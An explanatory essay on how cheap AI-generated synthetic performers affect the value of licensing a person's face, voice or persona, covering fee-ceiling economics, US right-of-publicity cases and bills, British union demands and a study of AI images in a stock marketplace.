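# Licensing a face, voice or persona when synthetic performers are cheap

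## What a person sells when they license a face, a voice or a persona

A likeness licence is paid permission to use the features by which others can recognise a person, such as their face, voice, name or characteristic manner. Advertisers, film studios, game developers and audiobook publishers buy such licences. A footballer sells one by letting a razor company put their face on its packaging, and a model sells one by signing a form that lets a photo agency resell a portrait to any business. In the United States these deals rest largely on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity.

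Until recently, a buyer who wanted a new performance from somebody usually had to put that person in front of a camera or microphone. Software can now create a digital replica, which is a copy of a particular person that can speak lines and make gestures the person never did. It can also generate a synthetic performer, a figure who passes for a human performer but whom nobody could recognise as any real person. An advertiser who uses a synthetic performer has nobody to pay for a likeness licence. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, notes that image and video systems now produce convincing depictions of people at low marginal cost. People who earn a living from how they look or sound therefore need to know which likeness licences will still bring in money, which depends on what the buyer is paying for.

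### Work, appearance and identity

A performer's fee can cover three things. The first is the work of performing, such as turning up, taking direction and repeating a line until it sounds right. The second is a generic human appearance or voice, which a background extra or the narrator of a lift-safety recording supplies. Any of several thousand people could do either job. The third is a recognisable identity, which matters when the audience recognises the performer. A film star on a set supplies all three under one contract, so the parties have seldom needed to price them separately.

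A digital replica lets a buyer use a person's identity without that person doing any work. Mundy (2026), writing about actors who sign away their likeness in perpetuity, uses the example of "SeinfeldVision", a plot from the sitcom *30 Rock* in which a network digitally inserts Jerry Seinfeld into its other programmes. Viewers suppose that Seinfeld has spent months in the studio, but he has been on holiday. *Digital Replicas*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the real example of James Dean, who died in a car crash in 1955 and was cast in a new film in 2019. A stunt double is the opposite case, since the double does the work and the production would rather nobody recognised the double.

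The most exact definitions of a digital replica and a synthetic performer come from a labour contract. The contract, from SAG-AFTRA (2025), the union of American film, television and advertising performers, defines a digital replica as a computer program, made at least partly from a performer's voice, image or performance, that "can independently generate new performances". Ordinary editing, such as retouching a jawline or tidying a recorded line, doesn't count because it only changes a performance that took place. A synthetic performer is a digital asset that gives the clear impression of a human performer but is not voiced by a human and is not a digital replica. The producer must also know, or be in a position where they should know, that nobody could recognise it as an identifiable human performer.

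New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, defines them much as the union contract does. Under the act, the figure must give the impression of a visual performance by a human "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". But an invented face that speaks with a hired actor's voice seems to count as a synthetic performer in New York, while it does not under the union contract.

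Both definitions depend on whether a real person is recognisable, regardless of how much of the image software produced. A replica of a real person, however artificial, is therefore not a "synthetic performer" under New York's law, as Ren points out. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that an advertiser who alters footage of a real person until nobody could recognise them may have created a synthetic performer.

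Ren tested whether AI systems wrongly assume that an AI-generated picture of a person needs nobody's permission. Five systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, received a picture of Ren, a fictional company's request to use it in a skincare advertisement, and a rule that any such use needs the person's valid authorisation. With no licence on file, they approved none of 29 requests. When Ren added a record of the picture's origin, they approved 5 of 30, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as owner of the copyright in the file. All 13 wrong approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, and none involved the camera photograph. Ren acknowledges that one person's face cannot show how common the error is. The error is still useful to know about, because copyright in a picture and permission from the person in it are bought separately.

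### One advertisement, three ways to cast it

The script for a mattress company's thirty-second online video calls for one person, who wakes up, stretches and says two sentences to the camera.

The company can hire an actor, who travels to a studio and acts out waking up a dozen times while a crew films. The company pays a session fee, which is the union minimum for one working session on a commercial, and then use fees for as long as the video runs. In return, it gets the actor's work, a human appearance and any recognition the actor has.

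A company can also license a digital replica of an actor. Someone at an agency types in the action and the lines, and the software produces the movement and the voice. The actor may have spent an hour in front of a scanner some months earlier, or may not have been scanned at all. Qué!'s *Creadores y clonación IA* (2026) describes a campaign fronted by a replica of the content creator Jonan Wiergo, which the makers built using only photographs from Wiergo's Instagram account. The company gets the actor's appearance and identity without any new work by the actor. The SAG-AFTRA contract still requires the company to treat each new commercial as an engagement of the performer, and to count any hours the performer spends helping to build the replica on the company's instructions as working time.

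The last possibility is to describe a person who does not exist and generate the video from the description. The company then gets only a human appearance. Some of the work remains in a different form, because someone has to write the prompts, discard clips with errors such as a sleeper with six fingers, and edit the rest.

A viewer might be unable to tell the three videos apart. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, says of replicas and synthetic performers that "there's very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities." The difference, in his view, is that a replica draws on a union performer, who has to consent and whom the producer has to pay. If no viewer knows the actor, the mattress company has paid three very different prices for a generic appearance. But the synthetic performer cannot fill the role if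 the script depends on the sleeper being a famous tennis player.

### The case for fees falling to almost nothing

The pessimistic argument about likeness licences starts from that comparison. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Most buyers need some human face or voice and do not care whose.
2. A synthetic performer who passes for human costs almost nothing.
3. No buyer pays more for a licence than the licence is worth to them over their next-best option.
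4. So the fee for most likeness licences falls to almost nothing.

There is good evidence that synthetic performers can be cheap. NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025) describes a thirty-second commercial for Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, which ran in the YouTube TV stream of a 2025 NBA Finals game. The whole cast was synthetic, including a bride fleeing police on a golf cart and a farmer lounging in a pool full of eggs. The film-maker, P.J. Accetturo, produced it in two days with Google's Veo 3 video generator, and needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips. Kalshi said the prompting, which replaced studios, directors and actors, cost under $2,000. Accetturo guessed that the ads around it had cost hundreds of thousands.

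The $2,000 excludes airtime and Accetturo's own fee, which Kalshi would not disclose. "Almost nothing" fairly describes the cost of the invented cast but understates the cost of the finished commercial. This does little to help someone selling a licence, because an advertiser using a licensed replica would also have to hire someone like Accetturo.

Whether most buyers care whose face they use is harder to establish. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, a company that sells AI-detection software. One file in eleven contained AI media, and in 70% of those cases it was made to look real. Advertisers are clearly willing to use realistic AI material, but the study counts AI media rather than invented people, and it cannot show how many of those advertisers would otherwise have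 paid a person.

A standard result in the economics of patent licensing is that no buyer pays more than the gain over the next-best option. In Baron, Pentheroudakis and Thumm's (2016) account of technical standards, a manufacturer would not agree to pay more for a patented feature than the feature adds to its profits, because above that price it would prefer a standard without the feature. A buyer choosing between a licensed face and another way of filling a role reasons in the same way.

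People who expect licensing fees to hold up can give four reasons. First, some buyers care whose face they use, and a synthetic performer by definition has no identity that an audience already knows. Second, the law prevents advertisers from simply copying a recognisable person for free. Third, union contracts attach charges to synthetic performers in some kinds of production, so they cost more than the price of generating them. Fourth, audiences may prefer people. Crabtree-Ireland, whom ITWeb quotes, calls acting "a craft shaped by memory, vulnerability, curiosity and choice", and Alok Saboo, a marketing professor, told NPR that "humans want to connect with humans."

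These four help different sellers. Identity and publicity law protect people an audience can recognise. Charges on synthetic performers could help an unknown actor, but only in work that the contracts cover. Audience taste could help anybody, but it is the weakest support for a licence, because a viewer who wants a real person may not accept a replica. That preference is a stronger reason to film the actor. NPR's evidence on taste is also mixed. In a 2024 survey, only 48% of younger consumers felt positively about AI-generated advertising, but Debra Aho Williamson, the analyst who cited the survey, thought the Kalshi commercial got attention because AI had made it.

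I think the pessimistic argument is valid, so the disagreement has to be about how many buyers its premises describe and how much money the exceptions involve.

### The fee ceiling

The fee ceiling is the most a buyer would pay for a likeness licence before choosing another option. Suppose the mattress company is comparing a licensed replica with a synthetic performer. With the replica it earns revenue Rₚ, pays Cₚ to produce the video, bears an expected legal cost Lₚ and pays the fee F. With the synthetic performer the corresponding amounts are Rₛ, Cₛ and Lₛ, and in place of a fee there may be a charge T, if a contract or a law imposes one. The company takes the licence only if

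Rₚ − Cₚ − Lₚ − F ≥ Rₛ − Cₛ − Lₛ − T

which rearranges to

F ≤ (Rₚ − Rₛ) + (Cₛ − Cₚ) + T + (Lₛ − Lₚ)

The most a buyer would pay for the licence is the sum of the extra revenue the real person brings, any saving in production cost, any charge on using a synthetic performer, and any legal risk the licence removes.

Patent law has an exact counterpart to the revenue and cost terms. According to a comment on patent damages in the files of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a feature has an economic value of $1 per unit if consumers value it at $1 more than the next-best alternative, or if it cuts manufacturing cost by $1. For a likeness, most of the extra revenue will usually be a recognition premium, the additional money a buyer earns because the audience knows the person. An unknown actor has no recognition premium, but would still bring in some extra revenue if the audience prefers real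 people.

The production savings from licensing a replica are easy to overestimate. Lanzi (2026), in *Estamos haciendo campañas 100% prompteadas, sin prender cámaras*, reports from Argentina that AI can cut advertising costs by up to 50%, but that saving is relative to filming, and a synthetic performer provides it as well as a replica does. Compared with a synthetic performer, a replica may save nothing, and it could cost more if the person insists on approving every clip.

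The charge T belongs in the sum because the buyer avoids it by taking the licence. Sidak (2013), in *The Meaning of FRAND, Part I*, makes the same point about patents, whose incremental value must include what the user would have paid to acquire the next-best alternative. Legal risk includes the chance that an invented face looks like a real person, or of a dispute with a union. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that uncertainty over how an arbitrator would rule "is itself a deterrent" to studios. A licence also carries risks, for instance that the advertiser goes beyond the uses the person agreed to, so only the difference between the two risks counts.

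The company's alternatives to a synthetic performer also limit what it will pay for a licence. The company could film the same actor. If the filmed video would earn as much as the replica, the licence can cost no more than the actor's wage plus whatever the company saves by not filming. It could also film a rival, in which case the limit also depends on any difference in the revenue the two people bring. The lowest of these limits sets the maximum fee. For unknown actors it will usually be the one set by the synthetic performer, and for stars it will often be the one set by the cost of filming the star or a comparable star.

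The company might also copy the star without permission. An unlicensed replica would bring in the same revenue for the same production cost, so the licence is worth buying only up to the expected cost of being sued. Recognition makes the star valuable, but the right of publicity lets the star charge for a replica. If copying carried no penalty, a star could be worth millions to an advertiser and still collect nothing for a replica.

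### Where the fee lands below the ceiling

The most a buyer would pay is only the upper limit on the price. Sidak (2017), in *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages*, describes a bargaining range that runs from the least the seller would accept to that maximum. For a likeness licence, the seller's minimum reflects the time the replica takes to make, the bookings the person may lose later and the embarrassment it could cause. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a model of payment for musicians whose work feeds generative systems, gives the usual formula for the split. The seller receives the value of their outside option plus a share of the surplus, and the share depends on their bargaining power. A platform can make take-it-or-leave-it offers to most creators, but it has to bargain with one who is hard enough to replace.

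Unknown performers are easy to replace, which pulls their fee below the ceiling. In *Can licences for value-adding technology be worth nothing?*, Sääskilahti and Tuffin describe two firms that offer equally good technology for a new phone standard. Either technology would add $200 billion of value, and each firm has already spent $20 billion on development. Only one can win, and the loser gets nothing. The development money is spent whether a firm wins or loses, so the two undercut each other until the price reaches zero. A thousand actors with pleasant, unfamiliar faces are in much the same position, since each already has the face and a licence takes little of their time. The buyer needs only one of them and pays roughly the lowest fee any of them will accept.

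The comparison weakens after a campaign has run for a while. Once viewers associate the mattress with a particular actor, replacing that actor would lose the company some of the recognition it has paid to build, so the actor can ask for more at renewal.

A union minimum stops members from undercutting each other, because none may accept less. It works only if it is below the most a buyer would pay before choosing the alternative. If the minimum is higher, the buyer chooses the alternative, and the actor loses the smaller fee the buyer would have paid.

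### A worked example

The dollar figures here are invented. The mattress company expects its video to earn $100,000 with a synthetic performer and cost $2,000 to produce. It puts the expected cost of a legal claim over the invented face at $300, and a licence would remove that risk. The union session fee is $1,000. The SAG-AFTRA contract sets the minimum for a commercial made with a replica at 1.5 session fees, which is $1,500 here. The example leaves out use fees for simplicity. Filming the unknown actor would cost $21,000, including the session fee. Filming the star would cost $310,000, including $250,000 for the star. The star's replica costs $7,000 to produce because the star's agents want several rounds of approval.

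| | Unknown actor | Unknown actor, with a charge on synthetic performers | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Production saving | $0 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Charge avoided | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Legal risk removed | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Limit set by the synthetic performer | $300 | $2,800 | $395,300 |
| Limit set by filming the same person | $19,000 | $19,000 | $303,000 |
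| Fee ceiling | $300 | $2,800 | $303,000 |

With no charge for using a synthetic performer, the unknown actor's licence is worth $300 to the company, but the union minimum is $1,500, so the company uses a synthetic performer instead. A charge of $1,000 would raise the most the company would pay for the licence to $1,300, which is still too low, but a charge of $2,500 would raise it to $2,800 and make a deal possible. The fee would probably still settle near $1,500, because plenty of other actors would accept the minimum. With the $2,500 charge but no union, the fee might settle at $200, if that is what the least demanding actor wants, and the company would keep the remaining $2,600 of value.

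The synthetic performer has little effect on the star's fee. The company's option of filming the star in person limits the fee to $303,000, and a rival could lower that ceiling. If another celebrity would bring in $350,000 of extra revenue and could be filmed for $240,000 in total, the ceiling drops to $283,000. Without the rival, if the star would refuse anything under $150,000 and the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the $153,000 difference equally and the fee is $226,500.

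The unknown actor's result is sensitive to audience taste. If viewers bought 2% more mattresses because the sleeper was a real person, and felt the same way about a replica of one, the extra revenue would be $2,000. The ceiling would rise to $2,300, enough to cover the union minimum even without a charge on synthetic performers. On a campaign that earned $10 million, the same 2% would add $200,000.

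## What publicity law protects and what it leaves open to invented performers

The star in the mattress example could charge as much as $303,000 for a replica only if copying the star without permission would have cost the company at least that much. In the United States, most of that cost comes from the right of publicity, which is a matter of state law and so varies by state. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 35 states that recognised the right in 2020. Heirs can control a dead person's likeness for 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Oklahoma and perhaps indefinitely in Tennessee.

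### From flour posters to baseball cards

The right of publicity grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected Abigail Roberson's claim against a flour company that had put her portrait on 25,000 posters without permission. After a public outcry, the state legislature passed a statute in 1903 that, as amended, still bars advertisers from using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice without written consent. The statute treated the wrong as an invasion of privacy, which fit Roberson's complaint. *Digital Replicas* explains that this approach worked badly for film stars and athletes, who welcomed the attention and objected only to someone else keeping the money.

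In 1953 a federal appeals court in New York recognised what Judge Jerome Frank called a right of publicity, in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*. Haelan had bought from baseball players the exclusive right to sell gum with their photographs, and Topps, a rival gum maker, used photographs of the same players. Topps argued that a player had only a right to be left alone, which he could waive but not sell, so Haelan had nothing to enforce against a competitor. Frank rejected the argument, writing that famous people "would feel sorely deprived if they no longer received money" for authorising advertisements. A player could therefore grant one company the exclusive use of his picture.

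The right recognized in *Haelan* was worth more than permission because it could exclude competitors. Mundy-Jackson notes in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* that the central issue was whether one gum company could shut out another. An advertiser will pay extra for a face that competitors cannot use. But the photographs in *Haelan* were genuine, so the decision left open what happens when an advertiser imitates somebody. Although Frank was interpreting New York law, the state's own courts later declined to follow the decision, and New York has no right of publicity beyond its statutes.

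### An imitated voice and a robot in a wig

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When Midler declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like the original record as she could. Midler had no copyright claim, because Ford had permission to use the song and the commercial contained no recording of her. She also had no claim under California's publicity statute, which covers a person's actual voice but not an imitation. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, nonetheless held in *Midler v. Ford* that Ford and the agency had appropriated Midler's identity. A jury later awarded $400,000.

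The court limited the rule to cases where an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell something. It does not protect a session singer whose voice nobody would recognize.

Four years later the same court went further in *White v. Samsung*. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig and gown, standing beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show Vanna White co-hosted. The court agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, since nobody could have mistaken it for her. But readers still knew whom Samsung meant, and the court held that an advertiser can appropriate a person's identity without using their name, face or voice. White went to trial and won $403,000. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the court had given celebrities control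 over anything that reminds the public of them.

All three cases were about selling goods. In most states the right does not cover expressive works, such as films, novels and television dramas. According to *Digital Replicas*, this is why a series such as *The Crown* can portray real people without their consent. A producer who puts an unlicensed replica of an actor into a feature film may therefore have a defence that an advertiser would lack. The right does not cover news either. Mundy-Jackson notes that Nike has a lifetime deal with the basketball player LeBron James but cannot stop the sports channel ESPN from running stories about him. The US Supreme Court has heard one case on the right, in 1977, and held that freedom of speech did not protect a television station that had broadcast the whole of Hugo Zacchini's fifteen-second human cannonball act.

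Copyright does little to fill that gap. In *Garcia v. Google*, which Khoriaty describes in *Artificial Actors*, an actress performed a scene for what she believed was an action thriller and later found it in a very different film. The Ninth Circuit held that she had no copyright in her performance. The studio normally owns the copyright in the whole film, including everyone's work in it.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

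Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage were working voice actors who, unlike Midler and White, were not famous. Their lawsuit against Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, shows what the law can do for someone like the unknown actor in the mattress example.

Lehrman and Sage say that anonymous clients hired them through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 to record scripts. The clients told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research and told Sage that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. The clients worked for Lovo, which later sold clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

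In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, allowed some of their claims to proceed. He upheld the claim for breach of contract because the clients had made promises about how they would use the recordings. He also upheld the claim under New York's 1903 statute, which he read as covering a digital clone of a voice. The other claims he allowed were those under the state's consumer protection law and a copyright claim over Lovo's use of original recordings beyond what the licence allowed.

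The trademark claims failed. Federal trademark law protects signs that tell buyers who stands behind a product, and Oetken found that the two voices were instead what the actors sold. Most of the copyright claims failed too. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds but not new sounds that imitate them, so the clones' output did not infringe. Oetken also dismissed the claim that training the software on the recordings was an infringement, because the complaint had not explained how. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not decide whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged.

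The surviving claims rest on what Lovo did to Lehrman and Sage. A company that generated a narrator's voice without cloning anyone's would not have used their voices or broken a promise to them.

### A clone, a lookalike, a blend and a coincidence

A star has the clearest claim against an advertiser who clones them without permission, since Midler won even though the advertiser had only used an imitator. How much the claim deters copying depends on how likely the star is to sue and win. If the mattress company put that chance at 60% and the award at $400,000, copying would cost it $240,000 in damages on average. It would also have to pay lawyers, and a judge might order the video off the air. If those costs were small, the threat of a lawsuit would justify a fee of only about $240,000, well below the $303,000 that the licence is otherwise worth.

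The threat is much weaker for an unknown actor. Everybody has the right, famous or not, but damages depend on the market value of the likeness, and Mundy-Jackson asks what remedy is left to a person whose likeness has none. On top of any profits from the use, California's statute sets minimum damages of $750, half the $1,500 union minimum in the mattress example. California also makes the loser pay the winner's lawyers, which probably deters more advertisers than the damages do.

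A deliberate lookalike is close to the facts of *Midler*. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an advertisement in which a model posed as Jacqueline Onassis. Generated voices raise the same problem. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) recalls how Scarlett Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to voice its ChatGPT assistant, and the company then released a voice called Sky that sounded a lot like hers in the film *Her*. OpenAI withdrew the voice after Johansson's lawyers wrote to it. The company maintained that Sky belonged to another actress speaking naturally, and no court ruled on whether that would have been a defense. If an advertiser generates a face or voice from a text prompt, the prompt may settle the question of intent. A prompt that names the star would help a plaintiff as much as the agency's instructions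 to the backing singer helped Midler.

A face blended from many people gives none of them a publicity claim if nobody can recognise them in it. A plaintiff has to show that the advertiser used their identity, and having a photograph among a million in the training data does not prove that. Some other law might apply to the photographs, but the photographer usually owns the copyright. If viewers recognise one contributor in the blend, it becomes a lookalike.

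The hardest case to predict is a generated face that happens to resemble a real person. California's statute requires the use to be knowing, and the defendants in *Midler* had imitated Midler on purpose, so an advertiser who had nobody in mind has a good defense. That defense becomes weak if the advertisement keeps running after the person complains. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, would address coincidental resemblance directly. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that senators amended the bill to limit liability when the person resembled is not famous. An advertiser whose invented performer resembled a famous person would still be at risk.

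That amendment would slightly weaken unknown actors' bargaining position. With no charge on synthetic performers, the unknown actor's licence was worth only $300 to the mattress company, for the legal risk it removed. Much of that risk disappears if a stranger can no longer sue over a chance resemblance.

None of these rules gives anybody a claim over human appearance in general. Mundy-Jackson lists the usual justifications for a property right in one's image: famous people have worked to build their public image, others should not profit from that work without paying, and buyers should not be misled into thinking that a celebrity has endorsed a product. Each justification depends on a particular person whose work or endorsement the advertiser has used, but a synthetic performer may take jobs from thousands of actors without using the identity of any of them. A broader right would also let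 an actor who owned the general look of a friendly man in his thirties stop every other actor with that look from working.

### Statutes and bills in December 2026

Since 2024, legislators have mostly extended the protection of real people to cover digital replicas of them. New York's measure is the only one in the table that directly burdens advertisers for using an invented performer.

| Measure | Position | What it does for a real person | Effect on the cost of an invented performer |
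|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, US Congress | Stalled in the Senate | Would create a federal right over replicas of a person's voice and face | None, beyond the need to avoid resembling famous people |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force since July 2024 | Protects real and simulated voices | None |
| AB 2602, California | In force | Voids some vague contract clauses on replicas | None |
| AB 1836, California | In force | Gives heirs at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica of a dead performer | None |
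| Synthetic performer disclosure, New York | In force since June 2026 | Nothing directly | A label, and a penalty for leaving it out |
| Copyright amendment, Denmark | Government proposal of 2025 | Would let anyone have realistic imitations of themselves taken down | None |
| Personality rights, United Kingdom | Equity's demand, with a government consultation promised | Would let people object to replicas, and performers license them | Possibly some, if the rights cover mannerisms |

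The NO FAKES Act would change the most, because it would apply in every state and to entertainment as well as advertising. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new and highly realistic electronic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". According to Roll Call, the bill would also prohibit products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove such replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each one. The bill includes exemptions for parody, news and documentaries. Because a replica must be identifiable as an individual, the definition does not cover an invented performer who resembles no real person.

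The NO FAKES Act has come close to a floor vote but has not had one. The law firm Manatt's note *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's deepfake bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. In late November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

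Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) has a similar reach within one state. It covers simulated voices, which California's statute did not cover in Midler's case, and makes companies liable for distributing tools whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person without authorisation. It also benefits record labels with contracts over an artist's work, through a provision that the NO FAKES Act would copy. It does not cover generators built to invent people.

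New York's disclosure act requires advertisers to say conspicuously when they know that a commercial contains a synthetic performer. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Radio advertisements are exempt, so invented voices need no label there. Adding the label costs nothing, so the act makes synthetic performers more expensive only if viewers buy less from advertisers who use them. If they do, a licensed replica of a recognisable person has an advantage because it needs no label, though a replica of an actor whom nobody recognises might not.

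In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, regardless of fame or commercial use. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with an exception for parody and satire. The proposal would give Danish performers a firmer basis for refusing a replica, but it would not restrict the use of invented performers.

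### What Equity is asking for

Britain has no right of publicity. On 30 November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, published an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, calling for "personality rights". Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett signed it. Equity counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories, and Bryant (2026) put the total above 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

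The letter calls for everybody, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", to have rights over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness to prevent malicious digital replicas. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) describes a fuller plan. Professional performers would get a property right, so that they could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everybody, including performers, could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution.

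The letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" goes too far. It is already illegal in the UK to create or share fake intimate images of someone without their permission, and a celebrity can sue a seller who falsely implies an endorsement, as Rihanna did successfully over a T-shirt sold by Topshop. But John Enser, a copyright lawyer quoted by Inquisitr, agrees that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas. Enser thinks cloning an actor's voice probably infringes rights in the recordings, but those rights may belong to a film studio, which could collect the money instead of the actor.

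Nandy's department has said it will look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and has promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year. For the licensing market, the property right matters more than the right to object. An actor can use a right to object to block a replica, but a buyer who wants to stop competitors from using the actor's face needs a right it can enforce itself, as Haelan did.

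Equity's demand concerns copies of real people, so it would have little effect on an advertiser who invented a sleeper from scratch. The exception is an invented performer with a real person's mannerisms or movements. If a synthetic comedian had a new face but a famous comedian's shrug, the famous comedian could have a legal argument, much as White did over Samsung's robot.

### Free speech and the danger of signing everything away

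The main objection to broad personality rights is that they could suppress legitimate speech. Senators Lee, Padilla, Cruz and Schmitt, who come from both parties, all raised concerns about the NO FAKES Act in committee, mostly about speech. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material. A platform that faces a $750,000 penalty for leaving up an unlawful replica, and little or no penalty for removing a lawful parody, will tend to remove both. The sponsors respond that people could contest removals by counter-notice, but Bos calls that system unworkable. TikTok and YouTube, which would have to run it, support the bill.

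The objection applies mainly to the duties of platforms. A legislature could let performers sue advertisers and studios that use unlicensed replicas, without making platforms police everything their users post. That would still protect most licensing income, because the buyers of likenesses are companies that a court can find. Equity and the American sponsors want more, because they are also trying to stop sexual abuse and political deception, and such material is often posted anonymously.

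Kozinski's complaint is harder to answer with a change of procedure because it concerns what the right covers. A right over a face is reasonably clear, but a right over mannerisms is less so, because two people can have the same walk and much comedy consists of imitating how somebody talks. Equity limits its demand to digital replicas, which should spare human impressionists, but a satirist using AI tools would need an exemption as clear as the one for parody in the American bill.

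The other objection is that people can lose a right if they are able to sell it. Mundy-Jackson cites *America's Got Talent*, whose contestants sign away their publicity rights permanently, even for media that do not yet exist. *Digital Replicas* recounts that during the 2023 actors' strike, the union's chief negotiator said studios had proposed to scan background performers, pay them for one day and use the scans for ever. Lawyers usually treat privacy as non-transferable, and a publicity right of that kind would protect the contestants. It would also undo *Haelan*, which rejected Topps's argument that a player had nothing to sell.

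Legislators have tried to let people sell the right while limiting the terms of sale. California's AB 2602 voids a clause that lets a replica replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person, but only if the clause does not describe the uses with reasonable specificity and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A clear clause can still give away broad rights. The NO FAKES Act would be stricter. According to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a page from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. Mundy-Jackson argues that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for AI-generated performances until legislators act.

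A studio will pay less to license an actor's likeness for ten years than to buy it outright, so an actor near retirement who wants one large payment may prefer to sell. A ten-year limit most benefits a performer who signs while unknown and becomes famous before the licence runs out, because the next licence will then sell at a star's price.

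## What happened when a stock image marketplace admitted AI pictures

The mattress company and the $300 it would pay for an unknown actor's licence are hypothetical, but stock photography gives some real evidence on the same choice. Stock agencies license ready-made pictures and video to businesses, and many of the pictures show people no buyer could name, such as a woman filling up a car. Before a photographer can sell such a picture for commercial use, the person in it has to sign a model release, which is about the simplest kind of likeness licence.

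In December 2022 a large stock marketplace announced that it would accept pictures made with generative AI. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) tracked the pictures that 1,841 search keywords returned there from 2022 into 2024. The study does not name the marketplace, which closely resembles Adobe Stock. Adobe announced its policy on 5 December 2022 (Hayward, 2022, *Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content*). Both pay contributors 33% of the net price, and Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* illustrates the rate with almost the same sum as a footnote in the study. The dates match less well. The study puts the start of the policy six months after the announcement, but Adobe was already accepting AI illustrations on the day of its announcement.

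### Open markets and closed ones

Because of legal worries, the platform barred AI pictures from editorial content, meaning pictures of real events, places and products that mainly the media license. This kept them out of searches on brand names such as Starbucks or Chanel. Goldberg and Lam treated each keyword as a small market of its own and compared about 1,450 that were open to AI pictures, such as "tennis ball", with the 395 branded ones that stayed closed. A before-and-after comparison alone would have mixed the effect of AI with everything else that changed over those two years, from the economy to the platform's search engine.

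The method, called difference-in-differences, removes the change in the closed markets from the change in the open ones over the same months. If sales fell by 10% in the closed, branded markets and by 38% in the open ones, whatever caused the 10% fall presumably affected both. Only the further fall in the open markets, from 90% to 62% of their original sales, would then be attributed to AI, a drop of about 31%.

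The method requires that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and in the year before the announcement they mostly did. They do not have to start at the same level, and they were far apart. Before the policy, 82% of new pictures in the average branded market sold, against 24% in the average open one. The method's weakness is that buyers can switch between the groups. Somebody who gives up on finding a good generic coffee cup might license a Starbucks one, which would raise sales in the closed markets and make the damage in the open ones look worse than it was.

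### What AI pictures did to supply and sales

Contributors reacted before many AI pictures had arrived. Somebody asked on the contributors' forum, "how can we compete?" In the six months after the announcement, new uploads in the open markets fell by 11%, and the number of contributors posting work made without AI fell by 16%.

AI pictures arrived in large numbers from the seventh month on. Goldberg and Lam report the effects on counts as changes in a logarithm, which need converting to percentages. A coefficient of 0.786 means that uploads were multiplied by e^0.786, or 2.19, an increase of 119%. The introduction to their paper gives 78%, which is the coefficient treated as a percentage, a shortcut that works only for small changes. It also gives the rise in sales as 39%, when the converted figure is 48%, but it converts the rise in contributors correctly. The percentages in the table, and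 all later ones from the study, are converted.

| Effect from the seventh month | Coefficient | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | 0.786 | +119% |
| New images made without AI | −0.217 | −20% |
| Active contributors, all | 0.636 | +89% |
| Contributors posting work made without AI | −0.247 | −22% |
| Images sold, all | 0.390 | +48% |
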